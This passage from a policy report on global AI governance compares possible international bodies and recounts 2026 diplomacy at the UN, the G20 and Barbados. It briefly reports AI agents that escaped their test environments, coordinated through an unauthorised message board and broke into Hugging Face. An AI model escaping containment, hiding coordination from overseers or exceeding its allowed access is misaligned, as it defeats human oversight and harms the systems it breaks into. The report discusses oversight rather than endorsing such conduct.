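| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | About 170 national bodies, including both powers | Experts lent by companies and governments | Rarely needed | None, unless a law adopts a standard | About three years |
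| Council of Europe convention | Open beyond Europe; US signed, China did not | Small secretariat | Not designed for secrets | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Years |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Led by China, open to others | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None of its own | Good for talks between leaders | None | Yearly |

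### Hosts for testing and standards

The Network is the closest thing to a working technical host, since its members have already run joint tests and written a common guide. It has no treaty and depends on voluntary contributions, relying heavily on Britain and Singapore. Admitting China would fill the gap in membership but would probably make the American and British institutes share less. The Network could avoid this by opening its work on methods to Chinese scientists while keeping results for unreleased models within smaller groups.

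The OECD is better at definitions and questionnaires, such as its incident form and the reporting system for the Hiroshima process. In 2024 it joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, which brought in some non-members, including India and Brazil. If governments wanted to recognise one another's AI tests, as they already do for chemicals, the OECD would be a sensible body to keep the agreed methods and arrange laboratory inspections. The G7 can give such work a political push, but it can't speak for countries outside it.

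American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in a committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. A new standard typically takes about three years, by which time developers may have replaced the models that prompted it several times. That is acceptable for a standard on how to keep test records, but too slow for a list of hacking tests. Companies also supply many of the experts, while a small country may not be able to afford to send any. Private auditors, rather than ISO, certify that companies meet its standards, so a framework would still need someone to check the auditors.

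At a G20 meeting in September, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. One UN body that could host a framework is the International Telecommunication Union, the agency for communications technology. Stokel-Walker reports that its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, thinks standards can turn broad safety commitments into practical requirements. In July the agency launched a commission with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Company executives may give useful advice, but they aren't independent testers.

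### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly gave the UN's two new bodies separate jobs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets states discuss it. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report, so the two overlap.

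The panel released a preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. These concerns are much broader than frontier safety. At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network for training and an initiative on environmental transparency. Many countries care more about these issues than about whether a model behaves deceptively during testing, and a universal body has to serve those countries too.

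The panel can also work faster than its yearly schedule suggests. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. The panel published a brief on the episode by September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is quick for the UN. The panel can give governments a neutral account of an incident, which most can't produce themselves, but it can't make a company hand over its logs.

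Neither body can set rules. The Assembly also confined both to non-military AI, so they would struggle to deal with an agent that broke into an army's network. Tony Oweke, the former Kenyan adviser who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to review their powers comes in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, though it would normally be a recommendation. Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them hold the power to slow AI development.

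### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the European Union, is the only one of these candidates with an AI treaty. Countries outside Europe can join the convention, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. Signing shows support, but a state takes on the treaty's duties only by ratifying it. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. In the first year, more than a dozen states and the EU signed, but none ratified.

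The treaty was written to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example when a government uses AI to decide who gets benefits. States needn't apply it to activities that protect national security, and they have some choice over how to deal with private companies. It also largely leaves out research on systems that aren't yet in use. These exceptions made the treaty easier to sign, but they exclude much of what a frontier framework would need to cover. Parties could add a protocol on testing, but they would be negotiating a second treaty before many of them had accepted the first. American ratification looks unlikely while the White House opposes international controls.

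### China's proposed organisation

Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested the city as its headquarters. The proposal focused mainly on sharing technology, helping poorer countries use AI and coordinating rules. A ministry in Ethiopia or Laos may find training and cheap models far more useful than another declaration about superintelligence. This gives China an advantage, and Western governments have been slow to respond.

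The organisation would struggle to host safety work because the United States is very unlikely to send secret test results to a body that its main rival founded and houses. China would have similar doubts about a body based in Washington. China also hasn't explained how the organisation would fit with its support for the UN as the main channel, and countries might attend meetings of both without either gaining the staff to test a model. The organisation could more plausibly take a narrower role by helping its members build testing laboratories that use the same published methods as the Network, which would make results easier to compare later.

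### An IAEA for AI

If no existing body is good enough, governments could create one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible jobs among four institutions: one to build scientific consensus, one to set and monitor standards, one to spread access to AI, and one to do safety research. Most later proposals develop one of these and borrow a design from another field.

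The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something similar for AI. This authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors count what is there, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy has to be to matter. If their findings don't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council.

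AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA uses as its threshold for a possible bomb. Inspectors can count chips, but the same number of chips produces more capable models every year. A thief can also copy a finished model and leave the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) responds to the proposal for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA.

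Politically, the IAEA is an even less encouraging model. Its strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France made no such promise and choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries like Brazil thoroughly but would hardly inspect the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers. Both countries can also veto Security Council resolutions, so neither would have much to fear from being reported to the Council.

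States accepted the nuclear bargain partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency also helps them use nuclear technology for medicine and power. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) asked whether an AI body could likewise both promote and control the technology. This would clearly appeal to poorer countries, but the help can be misused. India made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The problem is worse with AI because the same model can often find a software flaw for a hospital's security team and for the people attacking the hospital.

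### An ICAO for AI

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) offers a lighter design. It sets minimum standards for aviation and audits how well each state supervises its own airlines and aircraft, but it doesn't certify national regulators or license aircraft. Member states recognise one another's certificates if those certificates meet the minimum standards, and they can refuse flights from a state whose supervision is poor.

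Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization along these lines, with a stronger power to certify. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum rules for AI developers.
2. Each state writes the rules into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the state does this properly, and certifies it or withholds certification.
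4. Members refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell them advanced chips and other materials for AI.

This design has large advantages. Foreign officials examine another government's regulator, so they need much less access to a company's models. The organisation could be fairly small, and the threat of losing customers or chips gives states a reason to comply without anyone formally penalising them.

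Enforcement through audits depends on members being willing to cut off AI services from a country that fails. If the United States failed, Germany would have to block American AI services that its own companies use every day. European reactions to the June export order suggest how painful even a short interruption would be. Auditors would also currently find few federal rules to examine in the United States.

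Aviation safety is also easier to measure than AI alignment. Investigators have studied crashes for decades, and everybody agrees on what a safe landing is, but researchers can't yet say with similar confidence what makes a model aligned. A country can also turn unsafe planes away from its airspace, whereas an AI agent running on a server abroad can attack a country that has banned it.

### A CERN for AI

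CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954 by twelve countries that wanted to do research none of them could easily afford alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for an AI version in *The New York Times* in 2017. People now use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two different ideas.

The more ambitious proposal, made in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is a single international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. A worldwide moratorium would stop everyone else, whereas CERN never required rival particle accelerators to close. The moratorium would end the race between companies, but only if states could enforce it. The proposal would also concentrate enormous power in one laboratory, whose own model might be misaligned.

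The other idea is joint safety research without a monopoly, which is much closer to what CERN does. It could start small, perhaps as a larger version of the Alignment Project with a shared computing centre. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence models directly, and that companies might refuse to give it access to their best systems.

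CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. These rules suit research on the Higgs boson, which has no immediate commercial or military use. A safety laboratory could publish a way to detect whether a model is lying, but would have to withhold a new method of hacking into banks. CERN is one of the largest scientific projects in the world and costs more than a billion Swiss francs a year, but AI companies spend far more on infrastructure. A public laboratory would therefore have to choose problems that don't require the largest models, or borrow those models from the companies.

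Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) doubted that states would accept a powerful central body. In *Global AI governance*, they recommended strengthening existing institutions and the links between them. This would avoid years of argument over a charter, but it would leave no institution clearly responsible for the jobs that none does now, especially verification.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

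Political leaders debated the same choice in the autumn of 2026. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University. On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

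The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose legal duties on every member state. In 2004, for example, it required all of them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It can also meet within hours, so in theory it is the best place to handle a crisis. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can block a decision.

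Bengio, Altman and Amodei all addressed the meeting and asked for much more than incident reports. Bengio called for licences for frontier AI and rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quotes him as telling the Council, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." According to Xinhua, he also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

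Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This rule would be demanding if someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Countries would also build systems to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, and adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control.

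Amodei's narrow agreements fit the Council best. A ban on helping terrorists build biological weapons with AI would extend the duties the Council imposed in 2004, and no permanent member gains from refusing it. Licensing would be far harder, because the Council would have to decide who issues the licences and what happens to an American or Chinese company that fails to qualify. The speakers also didn't represent the whole industry. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

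Kratsios rejected global governance on behalf of the White House, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position.

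China risks little by taking its position for now, because American opposition makes it unlikely that anyone will soon ask it to admit inspectors. The United States does not reject all cooperation. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, promoted partnerships among free-market economies at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with technology supply chains. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity". The United States is therefore open to joining selective groups of countries, though it is more interested in using them to build AI than to restrain it.

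### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in mid-December 2026. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain's strong testing institute and its lack of a developer as large as OpenAI support that claim, but its access to American models depends on Washington.

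On 30 November Burnham named the hoped-for agreement the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

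AISI had warned the day before that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. The government plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. It has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which may help states without their own testers more than the principles do.

The third guardrail could change company practice the most. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). There, they could see internal models and monitoring logs that outside testers never receive. Committee member Liam Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The Compact would therefore need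 to settle what the experts may publish and whom they may tell if the company objects.

The G20's great advantage is that the American and Chinese leaders both belong to it. But it has no permanent secretariat and its priorities change with the presidency, so it could launch a framework but not run one. Its agreements also need consensus.

The current US presidency of the G20 has used that consensus for a different purpose. At the start of September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Ministers then met for two days in North Carolina (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026) and agreed on the "Carolina principles", which favour investment and wider use of new technology. Under the principles, governments should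 rely on existing rules for each sector where they can, and add new ones only for novel issues (Prokerala, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026).

Britain could argue that an AI system which improves itself is an exceptionally novel issue. It could also ask members to accept common tests run by existing institutes, without creating a new body. The Foreign Office has said only that it will publish its full priorities after Miami, in an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

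Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing". It lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), written for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. If so, Britain may have to choose between a strong text signed by only some members and a weak one signed by all.

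### The call from Barbados

On 23 November the UN and the government of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026, a UN report carried by allAfrica). He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by credible and independent oversight.

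The request was more modest than that language suggests. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), Guterres proposed that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted comparable evaluations and common terms, and said there was no single model for every country.

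Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a country that can't understand or supervise AI systems can't protect its people from them. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have basic computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that the summit's call to action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Although a Caribbean pool wouldn't train a frontier model, it could let local testers check whether an open-weight model gives safe medical advice in Haitian Creole, which no large institute is likely to do for them.

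A year is very little time to agree on a treaty. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was not established until 1957. States agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but it had one narrow purpose and followed a highly visible disaster. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the plan. The deadline is in November 2027, the same month as the Manchester summit. If the G20 members agreed on common tests there, they could bring the text to the General Assembly for other states to adopt or amend.

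### One universal body or a small club?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, described a trade-off between breadth and depth. A body with strict rules may attract few members, while one that admits everybody may have to weaken its rules. A central body spares small countries from having to attend many competing meetings, and it stops companies and states from choosing the most lenient forum. But if it is poorly designed, it affects everyone and is hard to replace.

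The strongest argument for universal membership is that it would include countries with no AI developers of their own. These countries can be harmed by an AI incident, host a data centre or become a base for a company avoiding rules elsewhere. They are also unlikely to respect rules that ten rich countries wrote without them.

A club can move sooner and trust its members with more. It also has some power over companies outside it. Suppose a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit, and following the club's rules would cost it $1 billion. If 20% of the profit comes from club members, leaving their markets would cost $4 billion, so the developer follows the rules. If only 3% does, leaving would cost $600 million, and the developer may leave. In this example, members must provide more than 5% of the profit for following the rules to be less expensive than leaving.

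Even a large club can't rely on this completely. A developer might launch everywhere else first and offer the model to club members once those countries had finished their tests. Their citizens would wait longer for the model, while criminals abroad could already use it against them. A club that included the United States could intervene in the launch itself, because so many frontier developers are American. A club without the United States would have to offer something developers want, such as a test result that many countries accept.

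The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, shows how standards set by a small group can spread. The G7 created it in 1989, and it began with 16 members. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, many through regional groups. They had a reason to commit because banks become wary of places that the task force lists as high-risk. Critics object that poorer countries must follow rules they had little part in writing.

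An AI club could reduce that problem by deciding, before it starts, how others may join. Admission should depend on what a state does, such as whether it tests models and reports incidents, and later members should be able to help change the rules. If the United States instead chose members for being free-market economies and China gathered its own partners in Shanghai, there could be two clubs whose testers never exchanged results.

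The jobs don't all need the same membership. Every country could help assess the evidence and name a contact for AI incidents, since neither requires sharing dangerous secrets. Tests of unreleased models would stay in small groups for as long as governments distrust one another. Verification of limits on frontier training would need to include at least the United States and China, because if either were left out, the other members would have little reason to keep the agreement.
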